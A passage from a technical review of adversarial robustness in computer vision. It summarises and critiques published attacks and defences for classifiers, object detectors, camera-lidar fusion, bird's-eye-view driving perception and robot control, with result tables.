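| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 121 and 151 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 78 and 108 |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 68 and 137 |

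MixedNUTS gained more clean accuracy than it lost in robust accuracy on all three datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-100. It made up a third to a half of the difference in clean accuracy between the two networks it combines. Every image passes through both networks, which adds 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet. Memory use also roughly doubles.

An earlier method from the same group, adaptive smoothing, trains a third network that adjusts α for each image. On CIFAR-100 it reached 85.21% clean accuracy but only 38.72% under AutoAttack, and it needed more computation than MixedNUTS. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 95.23%, just above that of MixedNUTS. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 4.27 points, but that gap matches the clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing rather than that of MixedNUTS.

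Reducing the accurate network to its top choice also blocks its gradient, so testing with an unmodified attack could overestimate the combined classifier's robustness. Bai and colleagues built a smooth stand-in for the combined classifier and ran AutoAttack with the stand-in's gradients. On CIFAR-100, an attack that followed the transformed scores directly left 42.97% accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack then found 12 more vulnerable images. With the stand-in's gradients, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack found no more. The results in the table include this adapted attack.

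### Changing activations after training

MeanSparse is cheaper still, since it adds no second network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, suspected that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information but give an attacker room to work with. Their add-on runs the training images through a finished robust network once and records the mean and standard deviation of each channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern. From then on, it replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

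```
output  =  mean      if the value is within  α × standard deviation  of the mean
output  =  value     otherwise
```

If a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, then with α = 0.25 every value between 0.5 and 1.5 becomes 1. An attack that moves a value from 0.7 to 1.4 then has no effect. But an attack that moves it from 1.4 to 1.6 changes the output from 1 to 1.6, which is three times the change the attacker made.

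MeanSparse raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. Recording the averages took under two minutes for similar CIFAR-10 networks, and MeanSparse slowed attack tests by 2 to 3%. MeanSparse gives ordinary networks almost no protection.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, because small changes near the mean have no effect on the output. They tested an adapted attack that avoids changes MeanSparse would block, but only on a small ResNet-18, where accuracy under the attack was 53.56%, against 51.56% without MeanSparse. But the stronger adapted attack on RobustBench left the large CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks slightly below their AutoAttack scores without MeanSparse, so the apparent gain on these networks has disappeared.

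### Options for a small on-board computer

A team that builds perception for a vehicle or robot often has few labelled images but hours of unlabelled camera footage. Robust self-training suits that situation best, because it needs only enough labelled images to train a decent ordinary network, works even if some of the footage is irrelevant, and adds no computation on board. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, though, so a million frames help much less than a million separate photographs. Training on generated images also adds no computation on board, but the TinyImageNet result suggests that a generator trained only on the team's own small dataset would add little. A generator pretrained on a broad collection of similar scenes would probably help more.

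The best network size is less clear. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), the most accurate networks were an ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-Small (22 million parameters), while the most robust vision transformer was the largest (304 million). Training a smaller network for longer on more images, as with the WideResNet-82-8, partly makes up for its size and moves computation from the vehicle to the data centre. The billion-parameter web model is far too large to run on board, but it could serve as the teacher in adversarial distillation.

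MixedNUTS is attractive if there is spare computing capacity. At 30 images per second, the ImageNet version needs about 4.1 trillion operations per second, compared with 2.0 trillion for the robust network alone. A team could mix two smaller networks, but it would have to check whether one larger robust network does better for the same computation. Bai and colleagues tried a larger network with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and it was no better than the original, although they hadn't retuned its training. Tuning the mixture takes few labelled images. On CIFAR-100, 300 worked as well as 1,000, while 100 shifted the balance by about 2 points towards clean accuracy.

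## Object detection and driving perception

A vehicle or robot usually needs an object detector, which has to find every car, cyclist and sign in view, draw a box around each one and name its class. This gives an attacker more outputs to disturb than a classifier does, since a classifier gives only one answer per picture.

### Three ways to make a detection fail

A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box well enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a true box of 100 × 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size:

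```
shifted sideways by 20 pixels:    8,000 / (20,000 − 8,000)  =  0.67    correct at a threshold of 0.5
shifted sideways by 40 pixels:    6,000 / (20,000 − 6,000)  =  0.43    wrong
```

Most mAP scores below use this threshold of 0.5, written mAP@50. A stricter version averages the scores over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers report mAP on a scale of 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, so 56.2 and 0.562 are the same score.

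The training loss has a part for each thing the detector must get right:

```
detection loss  =  class loss  +  box loss  +  presence loss
```

The presence score, which papers call objectness, is the network's confidence that a box contains any object. An attacker needs to raise only one part of the loss, because a car goes undetected if its label changes, its box shifts too far, or its presence score falls below the detector's threshold. After the network has run, detectors also delete overlapping boxes with lower scores, so a change in the scores can remove a well-placed box.

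Attacks on detectors take two forms. The first can change any pixel in the image by up to ε, as in attacks on classifiers. The second uses a printed patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, which can change pixels completely but only in one area. The same patch has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't describe such a patch, so a detector that resists one form of attack may still fail against the other.

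### Training on class and box attacks

In 2019, Zhang and Wang, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, studied small pixel changes to the input of SSD, a fast detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. Attacks on the class loss also made the boxes less accurate, and attacks on the box loss also caused wrong classes, because both outputs depend on the same underlying network. But the two losses had gradients that pointed in partly different directions, so an attack on their sum could be a poor compromise. Their multi-task method keeps the two attacks apart:

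1. It makes two attacked copies of each training image, each with a random start and a single FGSM step at 8/255. One copy raises the class loss and the other raises the box loss.
2. It computes the total loss on both copies and keeps the copy with the higher total.
3. It trains the detector on that copy alone, so this is adversarial-only training.

The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 classes, under PGD attacks at 8/255.

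| Training images | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Box attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Attacks without separate targets | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Stronger of class and box attack | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The multi-task method gave the best result under class attacks, but it lowered clean mAP by 24 points. On COCO, a harder dataset with 80 classes, clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8. Zhang and Wang also tried two published attacks that they hadn't used in training, though both still made small pixel changes. On PASCAL VOC, mAP rose from 0.3 to 28.5 under one attack and from 6.6 to 44.9 under the other.

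### Object presence in YOLO

SSD treats "background" as one more class, so an attack on the class loss can make an object vanish. YOLO detectors score an object's presence separately from its class, and this changes where an attack does the most damage. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) reports attacks on each part of YOLOv4's loss on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Clean mAP was 80.1. Ten PGD steps at 8/255 lowered it to about 70 when they targeted the class or box loss, and to 24.3 when they targeted the presence loss.

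Their defence extends the multi-task method to three attacked copies of each image, one for each part of the loss, and keeps the most harmful copy. It then adds the losses on the clean image and that copy, so this is joint training with equal weights. They compared it with versions that used fewer kinds of attack. The table shows mAP under a ten-step attack on presence at 4/255, for KITTI and for the traffic-related classes of COCO.

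| Attacks used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Class | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Box | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Stronger of class and box | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Total loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Presence | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of all three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, training on attacks against the presence part of the loss gained 21 points, about twice as much as training on attacks against the class or box parts. On COCO traffic, the choice of part made little difference, and the full method beat training on the total loss by only 0.2 points.

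Choi and Tian report clean mAP only for the undefended detector, so readers can't tell how much the defence reduced it. They also tested the defended models only against attacks on presence and on the total loss, not against patches.

### RobustDet and the smaller attack steps

The large loss of clean mAP led Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, to look for conflict between clean and attacked images. They took a robust SSD, trained it briefly on one kind of image and measured the loss on the other. For most images the loss went up, and attacked images harmed clean performance more than the reverse. Their detector, RobustDet, therefore uses different convolution weights for the two kinds:

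1. A small network, the discriminator, looks at the image and outputs a set of proportions that add up to 1.
2. Each adapted layer stores several versions of its weights and mixes them in those proportions.
3. The detector processes the image with the mixed weights.

Suppose a layer stores two versions of a weight, 1.0 for clean images and 0.2 for attacked ones:

```
discriminator sees a clean image:        0.9 × 1.0  +  0.1 × 0.2  =  0.92
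discriminator sees an attacked image:    0.1 × 1.0  +  0.9 × 0.2  =  0.28
```

Xie and Yuille's separate normalisation layers had the same purpose, but someone had to choose between them for each image, and the discriminator automates that choice. On PASCAL VOC, Dong and colleagues report 75.4 clean mAP, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under class attacks at 8/255. On COCO, they report 36.7 clean mAP, 5.3 points below the ordinary detector, and 20.6 under attack. Performance still drops sharply under attack on both datasets.

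The true gap is much wider, because an attacker can also fool the discriminator. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested RobustDet with its published code and weights, keeping the budget of 8/255 and changing only the PGD step size, from 8/255 to 2/255. RobustDet's mAP under class attacks fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The discriminator had reacted only to large perturbations, and several small steps got past it. RobustDet therefore kept its clean mAP but had almost no robustness.

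The multi-task method also lost its advantage in the same test. An SSD trained with it reached 19.6 mAP under class attacks, compared with 20.7 for one trained on ordinary attacks on the total loss. Both had a clean mAP of about 55.

### A robust backbone matters more than the detector's design

Most detectors consist of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and smaller modules that turn the features into boxes and classes. Developers usually take the backbone from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Earlier defences mostly started from an ordinary backbone and added adversarial training only on the detection images, of which there are far fewer. Li and colleagues made the backbone robust first:

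1. They took a ResNet-50 that another group had already trained adversarially on ImageNet.
2. They attached the detection modules and trained the whole detector on attacked detection images, with the backbone's learning rate at a tenth of the usual value.

The second stage used Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training, so it took about as long as ordinary detector training. The method is sequential, but both stages use attacked images and only the task changes. It therefore tests the value of robust pretraining rather than the order of clean and robust training.

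The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, on PASCAL VOC. The attack is 20-step PGD on the class loss at 8/255, and all rows use the AdamW optimiser. With clean training alone, the detector scored 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under attack.

| Starting backbone | Learning rate of the backbone | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from ImageNet | full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
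| Ordinary, after clean detection training | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust, from ImageNet | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

With a full learning rate, the robust backbone was hardly any better than the ordinary one, so the second stage must have overwritten most of what the first had learned. SGD did less damage than the original optimiser, reaching 64.7 and 29.0 at the full rate. Lowering the backbone's learning rate preserved its robustness and also gave the best clean score, though still almost 11 points below that of the clean-trained detector.

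Li and colleagues then compared three detectors with very different designs on COCO, at a perturbation size of 4/255. ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about the same size as ResNet-50, and its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 48.8%, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50. Each table cell gives clean mAP and mAP under class attacks.

| Detector | Clean training | Ordinary backbone, adversarial training | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
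|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three detector designs differed by at most 2.5 points under attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T added 4 to 7 points and also raised clean mAP. For Faster R-CNN, moving some computation from the detection modules to the backbone added about one more point on both measures at the same speed. Small objects remained a weakness, and all three detectors with the robust ResNet-50 scored only 5 to 6 on them under attack, measured by the stricter version of mAP.

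The robust backbone was adversarially trained on more than a million extra images, so the comparison with an ordinary backbone doesn't hold total computation equal. But training longer from an ordinary backbone helped only slightly. Scores under attack are always upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. AutoAttack is too slow for detectors, and parts of it work only for classifiers, so Li and colleagues used PGD on the class loss, the box loss and a combination of the two. All of these attacks made small changes to pixels.

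### Segmentation and shared backbones

Segmentation labels individual pixels instead of drawing boxes. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "car", instance segmentation outlines each object separately, and panoptic segmentation does both. Li and colleagues applied their recipe to a panoptic model on COCO. They measured its panoptic quality, which depends on how many segments the model recognises and how well it outlines them.

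An earlier study reported a panoptic quality of 12.3 for the undefended model under attack, but a stronger attack lowered it to 1.5. The earlier study's robust model reached 15.9 under the weaker attack, while the model with a robust backbone and adversarial training reached 20.6 under the stronger one. The latter scored 72.6 for outlines and 26.1 for recognition, so it mostly missed or mislabelled segments rather than drawing them badly. Panoptic quality combines objects with background areas, so it doesn't show how accurately the model classified each pixel under attack.

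The backbone also affects how well an attack transfers between models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 11 undefended detection and instance segmentation models on driving images, with 40 PGD steps at 16/255. An attack built for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered that detector's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images lowered the mAP of a segmentation model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, and that of a segmentation model with a transformer backbone from 21.0 to 9.4. Using one backbone for several tasks saves computation in a vehicle, but it means a single attack can disable all of them.

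Chen and colleagues use disagreement between two models as an alarm. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six of them match in place and class, the consistency score is:

```
detector:             6 / 10  =  0.60
segmentation model:   6 / 8   =  0.75
consistency           =  2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75)  =  0.67
```

A low score suggests an attack. The best pairs of models separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.9%. The check needs no adversarial training and doesn't change clean mAP, but it doesn't recover the missing objects. Each of these attacks targeted only one model of the pair, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to fool both models in the same way.

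### Attacks on cameras and lidar

Many vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, tested whether a second sensor makes up for an attack on the first, using versions of YOLOv4 that combine camera and lidar data. Early fusion stacks the lidar's depth data onto the image before the network starts, and late fusion processes the two separately and then combines their features.

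On clean driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, early fusion reached an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. Before adversarial training, the fusion models were also more robust to attacks on one sensor than the single-sensor models. The attacks changed pixel values slightly or shifted lidar points.

Adversarial training against camera attacks lowered the clean mAP of early fusion from 0.361 to 0.200 and made the detector much less robust to lidar attacks. It even made the detector less robust to camera attacks, except very strong ones. Training against lidar attacks usually made the detector less robust to camera attacks too, though by less.

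A likely reason is that the network learns which sensor to trust. If training attacks the camera in every image and never touches the lidar, the network can lower its loss by relying on the lidar:

```
before training:                  score  =  0.5 × camera  +  0.5 × lidar
after training on camera attacks: score  =  0.2 × camera  +  0.8 × lidar
```

An attack that lowers the lidar evidence by 1 then lowers the score by 0.8 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this shift directly, and the lower score under lidar attacks is partly due to the lower clean mAP.

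Training against attacks on both sensors at once removes this shortcut. Early fusion then became slightly more robust than the original model to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar scan. Late fusion remained worse than the original under camera attacks. When a lidar attack affected only the points on cars, every adversarially trained fusion model did worse than the original.

Training on attacks that covered the whole image made the detector draw boxes that were far too large. Limiting the training attacks to the area of the cars almost always gave better results, even against attacks on the whole image. Like patch attacks, these limited attacks covered only part of the image, but they changed each pixel only slightly. The test set had only 202 scenes. Training used single-step attacks, so a stronger method might achieve more.

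### Printed patches and AdROD

Adversarial training can use patches instead of small pixel changes, but the detector then tends to learn the kind of patch it has seen. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, avoid attacked images altogether. They train on clean images and make the detector a moving target, so that an attacker can't tune a patch to the exact network in use. For every video frame, the full version, AdROD-I, works as follows:

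1. A generator turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of an ordinary YOLO detector. It does this ten times, which gives ten different detectors.
2. The same random numbers decide how to shuffle the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. Each detector gets its own shuffled version, so a patch looks different to each of them.
3. AdROD-I keeps the boxes with high confidence. It also keeps the ten low-confidence boxes on which the detectors disagree most, because a patch tends to fool some of the detectors and not others.
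4. It merges these boxes with those of the unchanged detector.

The changes to the weights have a compact form, so the generator needs about 10 million parameters instead of 635 million. Both kinds of variation are needed. A patch on a stop sign hid the sign from the undefended detector in 72.8% of images. Varying only the weights lowered this to 61.3%, shuffling only the pixels to 49.8%, and doing both to 19.5%. Keeping every box from all ten detectors lowered clean mAP@50 from 0.562 to 0.424, but the more selective merging in steps 3 and 4 raised it to 0.541.

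Two adversarially trained detectors each reached 0.539, so AdROD-I's clean performance is only negligibly better on this measure. On the stricter mAP, AdROD-I scored 0.358, compared with 0.344 and 0.346 for adversarial training and 0.371 for the undefended detector. The difference is larger for unseen attacks. The table shows how often a patch succeeded when adversarial training used only patches on stop signs.

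| Object with the patch | Undefended | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person (rectangular patch) | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light (wide patch) | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car (fixed patch) | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training worked as well as AdROD-I on the objects it had trained for, but much worse on the others. A developer could train on patches for all of these objects, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. AdROD-I also did well against faint patterns laid over a whole sign, but every detector failed once the patterns became strong enough.

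In an attack on AdROD-I itself, an attacker who had the generator but not the random numbers optimised a patch against two sampled detectors and succeeded in 25.7% of images. With ten sampled detectors, success fell to 15.3%. More samples should normally help an attacker, and the ten-detector patch also worked much less well on the undefended detector (22.2% instead of 62.1%). The optimisation probably hadn't found a good patch, so a better attack might beat AdROD-I more often.

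With a printed patch on a real stop sign, the attack's average success rate was 2.5%. In a separate test on a moving vehicle with a wide-angle camera, AdROD-I lowered the success rate from 75.9% to 31.0%, so the protection depends a good deal on the camera and the scene. The threat model excludes small changes to every pixel, so the results don't show how well AdROD would work against them.

Running ten detectors takes 13 times as long as running one, which leaves 5.4 frames per second on a small on-board computer. A lighter version, AdROD-II, runs only the ordinary detector until an object it has been tracking disappears abruptly for three frames. It then generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object again. AdROD-II ran at 13.9 frames per second under attack and at almost full speed otherwise. Wu and colleagues have no clean mAP for AdROD-II, because their clean test set contains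 single images rather than video.

### ARMOR and training with few images

A team that watches one street from a fixed camera may have only a few hundred labelled images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied this case with a YOLOv3 detector that looks for cars from above. The attacker prints a patch and puts it on a car's roof. They had 780 training images and 63 test images, and found adversarial fine-tuning unstable with so little data. ARMOR replaces it with three stages:

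1. Ordinary fine-tuning adapts the detector to the site.
2. The second stage blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random noise on each car. The detector has to learn from the cars themselves and not from their surroundings.
3. The third stage mixes these images with the unmasked ones, so that the detector doesn't come to treat everything that isn't black as a car.

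The main measure is the detector's average confidence in the real cars, rather than mAP. A detection normally requires a confidence above 0.5. For the last two columns, the attacker optimised the patch against the finished, defended detector. Average precision is the single-class version of mAP.

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, patch from undefended model | Confidence, patch aimed at the defence | Average precision, patch aimed at the defence |
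|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With random patches, stages 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| With random patches, stages 1 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| ARMOR, all three stages | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Without the third stage, the detector found cars all over the background, as its low average precision shows. Skipping the second stage gave slightly better results on clean images and the transferred patch, but worse results on the patch aimed at the defence. Masking first and mixing later therefore has some advantage over mixing from the start, though the full method also has one more stage of training.

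ARMOR improves confidence much more than average precision. Under the strongest patch, ordinary fine-tuning gives an average confidence of 0.14, far below the usual threshold, but an average precision of 0.95, because real cars still rank above almost everything else in the image. A much lower threshold might therefore recover many of them, at least at this site. With the usual threshold, only ARMOR detects most of the cars.

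Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR fairly widely, on both clean images and unseen conditions. ARMOR never trained on optimised patches, so every adversarial pattern in the tests was new to it. Under five variations of the attack on the defence, its confidence was between 0.48 and 0.66. On drone images of a car park, after training on images from that site, it scored 0.90 without a patch and 0.71 with the strongest one. With a real printed patch, it reached 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. Under motion blur, ARMOR's confidence in unpatched cars fell to 0.65, while the fine-tuned detector's stayed at 0.95. In the main tests the patches were on car roofs, and the threat model excludes small changes to the whole image.

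### Fine-tuning bird's-eye-view models

Many newer driving systems combine images from several cameras into a single map of features seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). They use this map to locate objects in three dimensions or to label each area, a form of semantic segmentation. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attack these systems with a printed pattern that covers an entire car, so that it works from every side.

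They optimised the pattern in a driving simulator. They rendered each scene with and without the car, compared the two feature maps around the car's position, and adjusted the pattern to make the maps as similar as possible, so that the model would process the scene almost as if the road were empty. They optimised the pattern only for BEVFormer-base and used the same pattern on the other models. On a real car with the printed pattern, BEVFormer-base lost about half of the detections it had made with normal paint.

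As a defence, they fine-tuned each model on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car. The table gives scores for six of the eight models, using average precision for detection and IoU for segmentation.

| Model | Task | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | detection | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | detection | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
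| BEVFormer-tiny | detection | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | segmentation | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer | segmentation | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
| SinBEVT | segmentation | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 |

BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, but the small version regained less than half of what it had lost, and the tiny version about a quarter. Lift-Splat-Shoot finished well above its original score for a car in normal paint. Recognising the camouflage can't explain that, so some of the improvement probably comes from additional training on simulated scenes. Fine-tuning on 500 more samples of a normally painted car would have shown how much.

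Lyu and colleagues call this adversarial training, but they kept the attack fixed while the models learned, whereas PGD training builds a new attack after every change to the weights. The models saw the same pattern in training and in the test, with only the camera settings changed. The score of 0.615 therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise a car with one known pattern. They give no scores for normally painted cars after fine-tuning, so the effect on clean performance is unknown. They also didn't optimise a new pattern against the fine-tuned models, which an attacker could do with the same simulator in about 20 hours on a single GPU.

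## Robots, whole-system safety and required targets

Accuracy and mAP measure one component, but the safety of passengers and bystanders depends on how the whole vehicle or robot behaves. Missing a car in one video frame may have no effect if the detector finds it in the next, but a single false "go" signal can cause a collision. Robust training could therefore make a system safer while lowering clean accuracy, or less safe while raising robust accuracy.

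### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested this on a four-wheeled carrier robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network, a ResNet-50, uses camera images to detect gestures that switch the robot on or off. Another turns 541 lidar distances into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward".

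They trained the gesture network on FGSM attacks with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. For the lidar network, they used a joint loss in which danger zones replace the usual perturbation budget:

```
loss  =  average clean loss  +  λ · average over all zones of ( worst loss within the zone )
```

A danger zone is a set of lidar readings for which the robot must not drive forward, such as all readings in which three neighbouring beams measure less than 20 cm. The training method calculates an upper limit on the worst-case loss, so the trained network provably never drives forward in these zones. Level 1 zones require three short beams, level 2 zones require only one, and level 3 zones cover a wider range of readings for the other beams.

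Each network then went through seven scenarios, including a narrow hallway for the lidar network and direct sunlight for the gesture network.

| Network | Training | Clean validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | ε = 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | ε = 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
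| Lidar | ordinary | 84.7% | 7 passed |
| Lidar | level 1 | 76.8% | 5 passed |
| Lidar | level 2 | 73.4% | 4 passed |
| Lidar | level 3 | 53.2% | 0 passed |

The ordinary lidar network passed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. The networks with guarantees were immune to this attack but worse at following a person.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is isolated, and the network is right on all similar inputs. A systematic error affects every input, such as steering that always pulls left. A conditional error occurs only in certain situations. The gesture network trained at 2/255 made mistakes in all seven scenarios, which they interpret as transient errors. The lidar networks at levels 1 and 2 made conditional errors, failing only while driving forward, close to the border of the danger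 zones. A network that must never approach an obstacle may become reluctant to enter a narrow hallway.

They also proved that the average loss outside the zones is at least as high as inside them. The proof assumes that the overall training loss stays above the limit enforced inside the zones, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also doesn't compare the network with an ordinary one, so the scenarios are better evidence that robust training added errors.

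They concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robot learning, but the gesture network experiment was a weak test of that claim. They retrained only the last few layers on 1,825 images, and the network lost clean accuracy without learning to resist the attack. At 2/255, it classified 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing among three classes. They also ran the scenarios without attacking the robot, so the results could not show whether a robust network would do better under attack.

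### The 2022 re-examination

Lechner and a partly new team repeated the tests with newer methods in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. They trained 456 models, using larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, more careful training settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

They added a driving task in which a network steers a simulated car from camera images. The training images came from summer and winter, and each network drove 200 runs in those seasons and 200 in autumn or at night. Most ordinary networks completed all the summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks trained with large attack budgets drove safely, although a larger convolutional network and a transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made every type of network worse in the unfamiliar conditions,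 especially in autumn.

For the lidar task, making the network 16 times larger raised accuracy at level 2 from 76.3% to 78.5%. The ordinary network of that size reached 85.2%. No network with a guarantee reached the 80% that the team considered necessary for acceptable driving.

The gesture task gave the most encouraging results. This time they trained all the layers, and tested clean accuracy on newly collected images.

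| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (iterative FGSM, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ε = 2/255 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ViT-Small | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8/255 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here because the two are measured on different sets of images. AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracy. Even so, the robust ViT-Large was only 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, and no less accurate than an ordinary ViT-Large.

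The paper still concludes that the harm to clean accuracy outweighs the benefit by an order of magnitude. This is fair if the benefit means the few points that most of the newer methods added, but it is harder to defend as a judgment of robust training in general. The ResNet-50 lost 17.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 53 points of robust accuracy, and whether that makes a robot safer depends on how often someone attacks it.

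### Later tests on driving systems and robot arms

End-to-end driving models go from camera images to a planned route in one large network, with modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movements and planning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, fine-tuned two such models, UniAD and VAD, on attacked inputs. Their method, MA2T, works as follows:

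1. PGD adds a perturbation to the camera images and to the input of each later module. All the perturbations aim to raise the total loss, because attacks on the separate losses could work against each other.
2. The model trains on the perturbed inputs. Every 100 batches, the code adjusts the weight of each module's loss according to how fast that loss is changing.

UniAD needed three epochs of this training, each taking a day, after 20 epochs of ordinary training. The table shows the planning error, which is the average distance between the planned route and a human driver's route over the next three seconds.

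| Model | Training | Clean error | Error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | ordinary | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD | PGD, ℓ∞ | 1.46 m | 2.31 m |
| UniAD | MA2T | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | ordinary | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD | PGD, ℓ∞ | 1.26 m | 1.42 m |
| VAD | MA2T | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

MA2T was better than plain adversarial training on both measures. For UniAD, it raised the clean error by 0.20 m and lowered the error under attack by 0.77 m. For VAD, it raised the clean error by 0.35 m and lowered the error under attack by only 0.11 m. The VAD figures are also doubtful, because the trained model's error under PGD was 0.89 m, lower than its error without an attack.

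MA2T also reduced planning error under snow, frost and similar disturbances by an average of 0.15 m. In the 2022 driving results, adversarial training instead made unfamiliar conditions harder to handle.

Planning error is measured on recorded drives, where the model's decisions don't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its mistakes change the situations it has to handle later. The two kinds of test can rank models differently. In *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD had the lowest planning error of five models, but UniAD drove best in the closed loop, completing 47% of the routes successfully.

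Zhang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator. An attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. After MA2T, the score under attack was 35.4 according to their table but 26.9 according to their text, so the training recovered either most of the lost score or only a little of it. They didn't report how well the trained models drove without an attack, so it's unclear whether the whole system became safer.

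Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed 18 × 18 cm patch lowered the success rate of a real, non-robust robot arm from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

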